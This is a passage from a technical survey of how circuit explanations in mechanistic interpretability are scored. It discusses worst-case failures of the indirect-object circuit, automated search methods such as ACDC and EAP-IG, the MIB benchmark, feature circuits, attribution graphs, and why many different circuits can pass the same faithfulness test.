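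In the worst pair for the indirect-object circuit, the model completed "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany", but the circuit's most likely word was "them". In the worst matched pairs, the circuit often picked the wrong name. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and the prompt ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model favored "Stephen", while the circuit strongly favored "Jacob". Such errors are failures even if the circuit was only supposed to explain the choice between two names, and they can't be dismissed on the grounds that KL divergence also counts changes to every other word.

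The researchers noticed that many of the worst sentences involved romantic objects, and suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. The ten worst pairs with unrestricted replacements only weakly support this. Four involve a kiss, but all four use the same sentence about Erica and Justin, and another four involve a basketball. The matched pairs support it more strongly, since eight of the worst ten involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. Results grouped by object also show especially poor worst cases for kisses and necklaces. But the dataset has only eight objects, so it can't show whether romance is the cause.

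The docstring circuit's failures have a clearer pattern. In seven of the ten worst pairs with unrestricted replacements, the replacement came from a single function, which had an argument called "file". The circuit usually output "file", although the original function had no such argument. This resembles the spoofing that Li and Janson described, because the replacement supplies evidence for a particular wrong answer. The failures still show that components outside the circuit can strongly affect the result.

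The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst unrestricted pairs, its top answer matched the model's. The largest differences came from pairing a year such as 1694, which leaves few valid endings, with a replacement year ending in 01, which allows nearly all of them.

A worst case can also be an artifact of the score. Wu and colleagues found that a tiny denominator can make the relative error very large. For one sentence, a circuit with 31 edges had a relative error of 0.27, but adding more edges raised it to about 80. The researchers therefore also report a pessimistic score, the largest error at a given circuit size or any larger one tested. The failures with necklaces and kisses were measured with KL divergence, which has no such denominator, so they can't be explained this way.

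Random sampling can give an upper limit that probably holds for a high percentile, though it can't establish the true worst case. To limit the 95th percentile, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sort the sample and take the value 96% of the way up. This limit is too low only if at least 96% of the sample falls below the true 95th percentile, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. With 1,282 independent samples, the limit holds with 95% probability. Their million pairs aren't independent because they reuse the same prompts. On the cautious assumption that the pairs count as only 1,000 independent samples, the limit holds with about 92% probability.

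### Prompts that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues showed that GPT-2 small does worse when the receiver's name also appears twice, but they tested only the full model on such prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested the circuit. They inserted "Mary was happy" just before John gives her the drink. A second version also included "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" appeared three times. They used 200 prompts of each kind and mean-ablated the paths outside the circuit.

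| Times the receiver's name appears | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Percentage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The three-step procedure gives no answer when both names repeat, yet on those prompts the circuit chose correctly almost every time and did better than the model it was meant to explain.

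Nainani and colleagues traced this success to the ablation. In the original sentences, only "John" occurs twice, so the circuit's duplicate token and induction heads receive information about repetition only from the second "John". In the new prompts, "Mary" also occurs twice, but mean ablation removes the information about this repetition, so the circuit suppresses "John" and outputs "Mary".

The difference appears in S-inhibition head 8.6. This head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

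This is a problem for the explanation because the experimenters must know which name is the subject's before they can decide which position to leave intact. On the new prompts, they therefore do the hardest part of the task for the circuit. This problem could not show up on the original sentences, where only the subject's name repeated. A high score on those sentences is compatible with the three-step procedure, but the circuit can also score highly on prompts where that procedure gives no answer.

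Nainani and colleagues then looked for the parts the model does use on these prompts. For the prompts with two Marys, restoring 10 edges that carry information from the second "Mary" lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.72 to 1.62, which is 77% of the model's. With three Marys, restoring 20 edges brought it to about 79% of the model's. They also repeated Wang and colleagues' search for important heads and found the same ones.

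The researchers conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well, since the model reuses all 26 heads. This is good evidence that the original study found the right heads, but the three-step procedure still can't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Name order may play a part, since the model's logit difference was 2.83 when the receiver's name came first and 1.20 when the subject's did. Previous-token head 2.2 attends more strongly to whichever name came first, so it may contribute to the choice, but the researchers left the full mechanism to future work.

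### New wordings and resampled datasets

Other changes to a task can require different parts of the model. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For the indirect-object task, for example, they added a third person or used letters instead of names. They searched for a separate circuit in each variant, keeping the top 5% of the model's edges and replacing the activations on the rest with those from a prompt with a different answer. They then tested each circuit on other variants of its task.

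A small drop could come from the choice of test prompts. To estimate this noise, they used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new datasets from the existing one and allows the same prompt to appear more than once. They counted a drop as a failure only if it was larger than the noise.

| Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
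| All four tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

These totals cover GPT-2 small and two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence that the mechanisms differ. If only one circuit in a pair transfers, its mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap.

A good score on a varied dataset can hide such differences. On Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition recovered −17% of the model's performance on a task about which object is in which box, and the box circuit recovered 12% on addition, where 0% is the performance with everything ablated. Rai and colleagues also searched for a single circuit using an equal mixture of both tasks. The circuit they found recovered 92% on addition and 70% on the box task, and 98% of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. It was faithful to both tasks because it combined the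 parts needed for each.

They also tried to separate mixed prompts automatically by grouping those that relied on similar edges. In four of the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the resulting circuits clearly specialized in different variants. Random groups also showed a boundary in two cases. For the pairs outside these seven, the automatic groups were not consistently better than random ones, so apparent specialization should also be compared with a random baseline.

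Some changes of input make little difference to how well a circuit works. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five Pythia models on copying repeated sequences of random words, varying only how common the tokens were. Circuits found by resampling edges on rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. Depending on the model, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on the kind of token used to find the circuit, so it could have missed smaller effects. The same methods did detect different circuits in small transformers trained to follow two different rules.

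Even resampling the original dataset can change which circuit a search finds. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) bootstrapped three datasets 100 times each and reran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models. It compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The average was 0.56, roughly the score of two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges. On average, the circuits gave a different answer from the model on 44% of inputs.

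Paraphrased prompts gave much more consistent circuits, with an average index of 0.80. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of the originals. The search method's approximations are only part of the problem. When the researchers ablated GPT-2 small's edges directly, an edge's effect still typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

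Another response is to keep only the edges whose importance is statistically clear. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) does this with a confidence interval for each edge's score:

average ± 1.96 × (standard deviation across bootstrap samples ÷ √number of samples).

The method keeps an edge if its 95% interval lies entirely beyond a chosen threshold. The formula for the interval divides the standard deviation across bootstrap samples by the square root of the number of samples. This makes the interval too narrow, because the standard deviation already estimates the uncertainty from having limited data. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the formula gives ±0.02 with 100 bootstrap samples and ±0.002 with 10,000, even though both use the same prompts. The filter may still help select useful edges, but "95%" overstates how certain they are.

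### Guarantees over a range of inputs

Some recent methods prove properties of a circuit instead of estimating them from samples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) searches for a circuit many times, deleting random examples from the dataset each time. It excludes unstable components and proves that, for the remaining ones, any sufficiently small set of edits to the dataset would not change whether they are included. The proof does not guarantee that the circuit behaves like the model.

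Hadad and colleagues prove that the behavior matches. They choose some inputs, a distance ε around each, and a tolerance δ, then require

‖circuit(*z*) − model(*z*)‖ ≤ δ

for every input *z* within ε of a chosen one. To check this, they join the circuit and the full network so that both receive the same input. Verification software then tries to prove that no allowed input makes their outputs differ by more than δ. A second version of the test keeps the input fixed and varies the replacement activations over everything the network could produce in a chosen region, so the result doesn't depend on a few sampled replacements.

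Their experiments use image networks, where a small change to the pixels is a natural kind of variation. Language has fewer such small changes. A guarantee for tiny changes to the embeddings of "John gave a drink to" wouldn't necessarily cover "John gave a kiss to", and changes in wording of that size were enough to expose failures in the indirect-object circuit.

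## Scores for automatically found circuits and feature graphs

Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit by hand and then scored it. In many newer studies, a program searches for the circuit, usually choosing parts by their effect on the same kind of score that researchers later use to judge the result. A high score then shows partly that the search worked, so what the score measures matters even more.

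### Two ways to search

ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) tries removing edges one at a time, working from the output back toward the input, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes. It replaces each edge's signal with the one from an altered prompt and measures how far the output probabilities move from the full model's, usually by KL divergence. If the divergence grows by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays ablated for the rest of the search. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

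GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing each one takes a lot of computation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all their effects from two ordinary runs, one on the normal prompt and one on the altered prompt, plus one backward pass. The backward pass computes gradients, which tell how fast the loss would change if a component's input changed slightly. The score for the edge from component *u* to component *v* is

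(*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · ∇ᵥ*L*,

where *z*ᵤ and *z*′ᵤ are the outputs of *u* on the normal and altered prompts, and ∇ᵥ*L* is the gradient of the loss at the input to *v*. If ablation would raise a signal by 2, and each unit adds 0.3 to the loss, the estimated effect is 0.6.

This estimate assumes the loss changes linearly with the edge's signal. Suppose instead the loss stays at 0 until the signal passes 2, then rises by 1 for each further unit. If the signal is 1 on the normal prompt and 4 on the altered one, ablating the edge adds 2 to the loss. But the gradient at 1 is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

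*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG to deal with this. EAP-IG averages the gradients over several blends of the two prompts, five in the paper's experiments. If the blends in this example produce signals of 3.4, 2.8, 2.2, 1.6 and 1, the gradients are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.6, and multiplying by the change of 3 gives 1.8, close to the true effect of 2. Blending also lets EAP-IG use KL divergence as the loss. Plain EAP can't rank edges with that loss because the intact model's divergence from itself on the normal prompt is at its minimum, so every gradient is 0.

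Both versions of EAP score each edge with the others intact, so they can overlook backups, as single ablations do. Most searches also ignore token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) criticizes this and extends EAP to score an edge separately at different positions. To compare prompts of different lengths, it groups tokens that play the same role. The indirect-object circuit specifies positions, so a search that ignores them can't recover all of it.

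### Why overlap is a poor measure of success

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC and evaluated it on language models by how much it recovered of the circuits found in earlier studies. This measure is only as reliable as the earlier circuits, several of which have since failed stricter tests. It also counts every part equally. If a behavior depends on a chain of ten edges, a search that finds nine of them gets 90% overlap even though the circuit it found can't pass the signal on.

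Hanna and colleagues therefore scored faithfulness. They replaced the activations on every edge outside the circuit with those from a paired prompt, such as one with "key" in place of "keys", and set 0% at the model's result on the altered prompt and 100% at its result on the normal one. They ran six tasks on GPT-2 small. On the subject-verb agreement task, EAP's circuits recovered nothing until they had 1,000 edges. Unlike the other methods, EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, which this task requires.

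EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks, but ablating each edge in turn, which takes more compute, sometimes beat both. On the indirect-object task, the circuits found by ablating each edge soon recovered more than 80% of the logit difference, while those from EAP and EAP-IG leveled off at about 60%.

On a task about categories, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems", EAP-IG with KL divergence found a circuit of 2,000 edges that fully matched the model's performance, which no circuit based on real ablations did. Hanna and colleagues warn that this circuit may match the model because it leaves out heads that normally hurt performance on the task.

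They also compared circuits across nine tasks by running each task's circuit on the others. Overlap and faithfulness correlated at 0.86, mostly because circuits with almost nothing in common don't work on each other's tasks. At moderate overlap, the relationship no longer held. The circuits for categories and for naming a capital's country had a node overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.58, but the category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals while the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. Overlap can't predict this difference because it is the same in both directions.

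### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* applies this approach to more tasks and larger models. Besides the network with a known circuit, it uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect-object identification, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the color of an object described in the prompt, and easy and hard sets of grade-school science questions. *MIB* mostly tests models on tasks they can do.

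Every prompt has a fixed altered partner, which supplies the replacement activations. A search method ranks the model's edges, and *MIB* builds circuits from this ranking at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The faithfulness of each circuit is

*f* = (circuit's logit difference − ablated model's) ÷ (full model's logit difference − ablated model's),

where "ablated model" means that every edge carries its signal from the partner prompt. Two scores then combine the sizes:

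- CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of *f* against circuit size. Higher is better.
- CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between that curve and 1. Zero is best.

*MIB* separates CPR from CMD because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. CPR is suited to finding the parts that help the model do the task, while CMD is suited to explaining what the model does, including the parts that make it worse at the task.

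Small circuits have little effect on either score. The area is measured over all sizes from 0 to 100% of the edges, and circuits with up to 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of that range. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing at sizes up to 2% and match the model perfectly from 5% upward. If we draw straight lines between the tested sizes, as *MIB* does, the method's CMD is about 0.03. EAP gets the same score for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, but this method would fail at the 1–2% that Hanna and colleagues were aiming for. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model would score 0.75, and random rankings score between 0.68 and 0.75.

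CMD can also penalize a correct ranking, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues. Suppose four edges contribute −4, 3, 3 and 2 to a model's logit difference, for a total of 4. A method that ranks edges by the size of their effect adds the −4 edge first, so its circuits score −100%, −25%, 50% and 100%. A method that wrongly ranks this harmful edge last scores 75%, 150%, 200% and 100%, which is closer to 100% on average. The objection is fair for small circuits, but a method that left out the harmful edge would never match the full model's logit difference.

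CPR has no upper limit. On the indirect-object task with Gemma-2, one version of EAP-IG gets a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. If *f* averages 3.20, its average distance from 1 is at least 2.20, so the two numbers must describe different circuits. Both circuits probably come from the same edge scores, ranked in different ways. Putting the most helpful edges first gives a circuit that outperforms the model, while ranking edges by the size of their effect, helpful or harmful, gives one that performs about as well as the model. A report that EAP-IG "found a faithful circuit" could mean either kind.

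### The leading methods

When the benchmark came out, the version of EAP-IG that blends the inputs had the best average on both scores. Part of its advantage comes from using the same ablation as the test. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, plain EAP has a CMD of 0.03 when it estimates the effect of swapping in the partner prompt's activations, 0.29 when it estimates the effect of mean ablation, and 0.30 when it estimates the effect of optimal ablation. *MIB* describes this as expected, since only the first matches the ablation used in the evaluation. The gap doesn't show that mean ablation finds worse circuits in general.

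*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark in which three teams entered eight circuit methods. The organizers scored them on hidden prompts. For the indirect-object task, these prompts had names and objects that were not in the public data. This table compares each team's best entry with EAP-IG. Each cell gives CMD (0 is best), then CPR (higher is better).

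| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03, 1.85 | 0.02, 1.63 | 0.08, 1.16 |
| Average of four methods' scores | 0.03, 2.43 | 0.02, 1.88 | 0.04, 1.19 |
| Better selection of edges | 0.02, 1.89 | 0.01, 1.71 | 0.08, 1.04 |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02, 2.24 | 0.57, 0.35 | No CMD, 0.45 |

The edge-selection entry applies the bootstrap filter from the last section and reserves part of the circuit for helpful edges. Its CMD scores were especially strong overall, but it did worse than EAP-IG on Llama-3.1's multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.14. The averaging entry had the strongest CPR scores. Its score of 2.43 on GPT-2 small means that its circuits, averaged over the range of sizes, prefer the right name far more strongly than the model does. Hidden prompts protect against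 circuits that fit only the public sentences, but a method can still be fitted to the score itself.

The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, but a newer method, RelP, has not clearly outperformed earlier ones. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same values on the current input, then computes gradients in a single backward pass. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and call it the best method on the benchmark. Its average CMD on Llama-3.1 was 0.08, but plain EAP also averages 0.08, and EAP-IG with blended inputs averages 0.10.

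All these results compare just two answers per prompt. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, instead searched for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates the model's full output distribution. They found that a small subgraph, mostly from early layers, can reproduce the model's most likely next tokens, so matching those tokens is easier than matching the full distribution.

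### Circuits built from learned features

A head or neuron often has several unrelated jobs, so even an accurate circuit of heads can be hard to interpret. Some researchers therefore build circuits from features, directions in a model's activations that they hope each stand for one concept. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation **x** as a sum of a few features:

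**x** = Σ *f*ᵢ**v**ᵢ + **b** + **ε**.

Here **v**ᵢ is a feature's direction, *f*ᵢ is its strength on this input, **b** is a constant, and **ε** is what the autoencoder failed to capture.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treat features and errors as nodes of the model. They searched for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars" followed by "have". They ablated nodes by replacing their activations with the mean at each position over the same dataset. They measured faithfulness with *MIB*'s formula, setting 0 as the score of the model with every node ablated. For completeness, they applied the same formula to the model with only the circuit ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

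| Model | Nodes that recover most of the performance | Neurons needed to recover half | Circuit interpreted by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | About 100 | About 1,500 | 86 nodes, faithfulness 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | About 500 | About 50,000 | 223 nodes, faithfulness 0.21 |

The comparison with neurons is uneven, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because one error node can hold a whole layer's unexplained activation at a position. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged the circuits. The tests also skip the first third of each circuit, because early nodes tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words from those used to find the circuits.

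The last column has the most sobering result. The researchers chose circuits with a faithfulness just above 0.2 for their case study of sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees", to keep the number of nodes manageable. They could describe a sensible algorithm, in which some features detect whether the subject is plural and others carry that information past the end of the clause, but the circuit recovers only about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb.

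Their completeness score is close to the deletion test that Chen and colleagues used, and it has the same weakness. Ablating only a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, so a circuit of just those nodes would have nearly perfect completeness.

Arora and colleagues reran this benchmark on Llama-3.1 8B, also with mean ablation, and found that small circuits may not need learned features. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of MLP layers. Using the neurons' activations instead, before a matrix mixes them, gave circuits about 100 times smaller. When they selected neurons with RelP, about 200 were enough to reach nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with sparse autoencoders.

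A circuit with few neurons can still be complex. When Arora and colleagues also pruned the connections between neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. They list as a limitation that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparse features that imitates the outputs of a model's MLP layers. Substituting it for those layers gives a replacement model whose parts are easier to interpret. For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement gave the same top token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The researchers included only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

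To study one prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model by adding back the transcoder's errors and holding the attention patterns and normalization at the original model's values for that prompt. Its outputs therefore match the original model's exactly, so a faithfulness score that compared outputs on that prompt would be useless. The attribution graph shows how the words of the prompt, the active features and the errors contribute to each other and to the answer. The researchers score the graph by how much of that influence comes from the errors, which nobody can interpret.

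The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the answer. In an invented graph, the answer gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from errors, and the feature gets half its input from the prompt and half from errors. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The completeness score is the average of 80% and 50%, with weights of 1 and 0.8, or 67%. It is higher because it counts all of the feature's input to the answer as non-error, even though half of the feature's own input comes from errors.

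On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph from transcoders trained on each layer separately had similar completeness (0.78) but a replacement score of only 0.37. Readers usually see a pruned graph, and the removed nodes count as errors. For another prompt, the default pruning setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70, while keeping 236 nodes raised it to 0.87.

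Both scores describe the local replacement model, which could reach the same answer as the original model in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes to the activations of both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Agreement was better for individual links, where one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The researchers therefore use the graphs to suggest mechanisms and then check each one by intervening on the original model.

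Fixing the attention patterns also leaves an important part of the computation unexplained. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended there, though choosing where to attend is the main function of an induction head. A graph can therefore score well and still leave out the step that researchers most want explained. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

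Arora and colleagues repeated one of that study's examples with neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Their search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model answered with the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer, although its label suggests an obvious step in the reasoning.

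### Models trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse models that avoid the need for learned features. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The nodes in these models' circuits are much smaller than attention heads, down to single neurons and single channels of a head or the residual stream.

The researchers fix a circuit's performance and measure its size, reversing the usual practice of measuring performance at a given size. For each of their 20 Python tasks, the search learns which nodes it can mean-ablate while keeping the task loss at 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. At any given loss, circuits in the sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Ablating the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest intact severely hurt performance.

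The target loss measures right answers, so a circuit can reach it without making the same mistakes as the model. The stronger evidence comes from circuits small enough to read. The one that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first MLP layer produces one signal that marks an opening quote and another that distinguishes single from double quotes. A later attention head uses the first signal as a key and the second as a value, so it finds the opening quote and copies its type. However, the circuit uses only 9 of the main components' 41 edges, and only some of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning on the full training data.

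Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues reasoned that extra text would dilute the average, and the intact model did fail on longer nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Like the test with repeated names in the indirect-object study, this one tests the explanation on new inputs without ablating anything.

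The researchers interpreted three circuits this way, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since applied automated checks to single weights, including weights from one of OpenAI's models. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had their own explanations in sparse models but not in ordinary ones.

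### One word, several quantities

The table shows what the two terms mean in these studies. Where a study doesn't use one of them as the name of a score, the entry gives the nearest equivalent.

| Study | Faithfulness | Completeness | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Gap between circuit and model (0 is best) | The same gap after removing the same heads from both (0 is best) | Mean, over sentences with three unrelated names |
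| Hanna and colleagues | Share of the model's performance recovered (1 is a match) | No missing parts, including harmful ones; not scored | Resample, from a paired prompt |
| *MIB* | The same share, combined over ten sizes as CPR (higher is better) or CMD (0 is best) | None | Resample, from a paired prompt |
| Marks and colleagues; Arora and colleagues | Share recovered by the circuit (1 is best) | Share recovered by everything except the circuit (0 is best) | Mean, over a dataset |
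| Ameisen and colleagues | Whether changes to the local replacement model have the same effects in the original | Share of important nodes' inputs that don't come from errors (1 is best) | None for completeness |
| Gao and colleagues | Circuit size at a task loss of 0.15 (smaller is better) | Damage from ablating the circuit (more is better) | Mean, over the training data |

A completeness of 0 is a perfect result as Marks and colleagues define it, but under Ameisen and colleagues' definition it would mean that every input to the important nodes came from an error. Arora and colleagues use "completeness" in two senses within the same paper, the second being that the importance scores of a function's inputs add up to its output. A method can have that second property whether or not the circuit it finds leaves anything out.

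## When several explanations pass the same test

All the scores so far apply to one explanation at a time, so even a perfect score doesn't rule out other explanations that would score just as well. Researchers can't test every candidate in a large model, but they can in a tiny network, where they usually find that many pass.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation meets the field's criteria. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in two directions.

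To find circuits, they tried every way of deleting neurons and connections, which amounts to zero ablation, and kept the 85 circuits that still got every XOR answer right. They then labeled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that fitted its activations. Each circuit allowed 536 sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 across all 85.

Next they started from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates, and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results, requiring 100% interchange intervention accuracy. 159 placements passed, including some for each algorithm.

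A circuit from another network of the same size shows how the labels multiply. XOR is 1 when "not both" is 1 and "neither" is 0:

| Inputs | "Not both" | "Neither" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One first-layer neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. If activations above −0.003 count as 1, the neuron computes "not both", but if the cutoff is 0.321, it computes "neither". A second neuron's activations follow the same order, with cutoffs of 0.230 for "not both" and 0.693 for "neither". The first neuron can therefore be read as computing "not both" and the second "neither", or the other way round. Both explanations fit the activations, and further choices in the later layers bring the number of explanations for this circuit to 24.

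Some of this ambiguity comes from the rule that every label must be a logic gate. Both neurons carry a signal with three levels, depending on how many inputs are 1. A researcher who could label them that way wouldn't have to choose between the gates.

The number of passing algorithms also overstates how much the explanations disagree. In the same network, four of 56 possible formulas for XOR passed the test perfectly. Two of them, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron stands for a statement or its opposite. The other two add redundant steps. The location of the steps is more ambiguous, since either of two neurons could represent "at least one".

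The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network, and no network had exactly one labeled circuit. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. The true totals are higher because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though there was no clear decline beyond four gates. This gives some hope for language models, which have to do many things with the same components. But Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. The whole network has at least as many if its earlier layers contain one working circuit.

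### Why a preference for simplicity may not help

Choosing the simplest explanation that passes the test can still leave more than one candidate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of an OR gate whose two inputs, nodes A and B, are both copies of the network's input. Either node alone is a perfectly faithful circuit under zero ablation. The two circuits are the same size, and swapping the nodes' names leaves the network unchanged, so no reasonable definition of simplicity could favor one of them.

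Researchers can distinguish these circuits by intervening on each node. If they force A to 1 when the input is 0, the full network outputs 1, but a circuit with only B still outputs 0, so it fails. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that pass perfectly. In a large network, however, backup routes may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose them.

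### Evidence from larger models

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. This is possible because subsets of components far outnumber the distinguishable results they can produce. Suppose 30 components each add between −1 and 1 to the logit difference. They form about 1.07 billion subsets, but every total lies between −30 and 30. Dividing that range into 60,000 intervals of 0.001 puts an average of about 18,000 subsets in each. If the model's answer doesn't depend on such small differences, many subsets will give the same answer.

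This invented example covers only one prompt, and each additional prompt would rule out some of the coincidental matches. The theorem shows that several faithful circuits exist, but not that the model relies on all of them equally.

Experiments on pretrained models suggest that the problem varies with the model's confidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied models from three families. It took groups of neurons of the kind researchers report as the cause of an answer and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

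Some alternative circuits are real backups. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work on Llama-2 7B, in which several parallel pathways wrote the answer at the same time. If a researcher found two such pathways, the correct explanation would include both. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in how to run a circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits did not function in the same way.

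Another kind of ambiguity arises between networks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small recurrent networks that had all learned to tell with 100% accuracy whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. The researchers looked for the smallest set of units in each network for which swapping in activations from another input changed the answer accordingly more than 90% of the time. The set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A circuit found in one model may therefore be a poor guide to another that behaves identically.

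### Matching any algorithm to any network

Interchange interventions are stricter than faithfulness scores, but they depend on where researchers look for the algorithm's variables. Because a variable may be spread over many neurons, researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new set of variables. They swap one of the new variables for its value on another input, convert the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. The map is usually linear, often a rotation.

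Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
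4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

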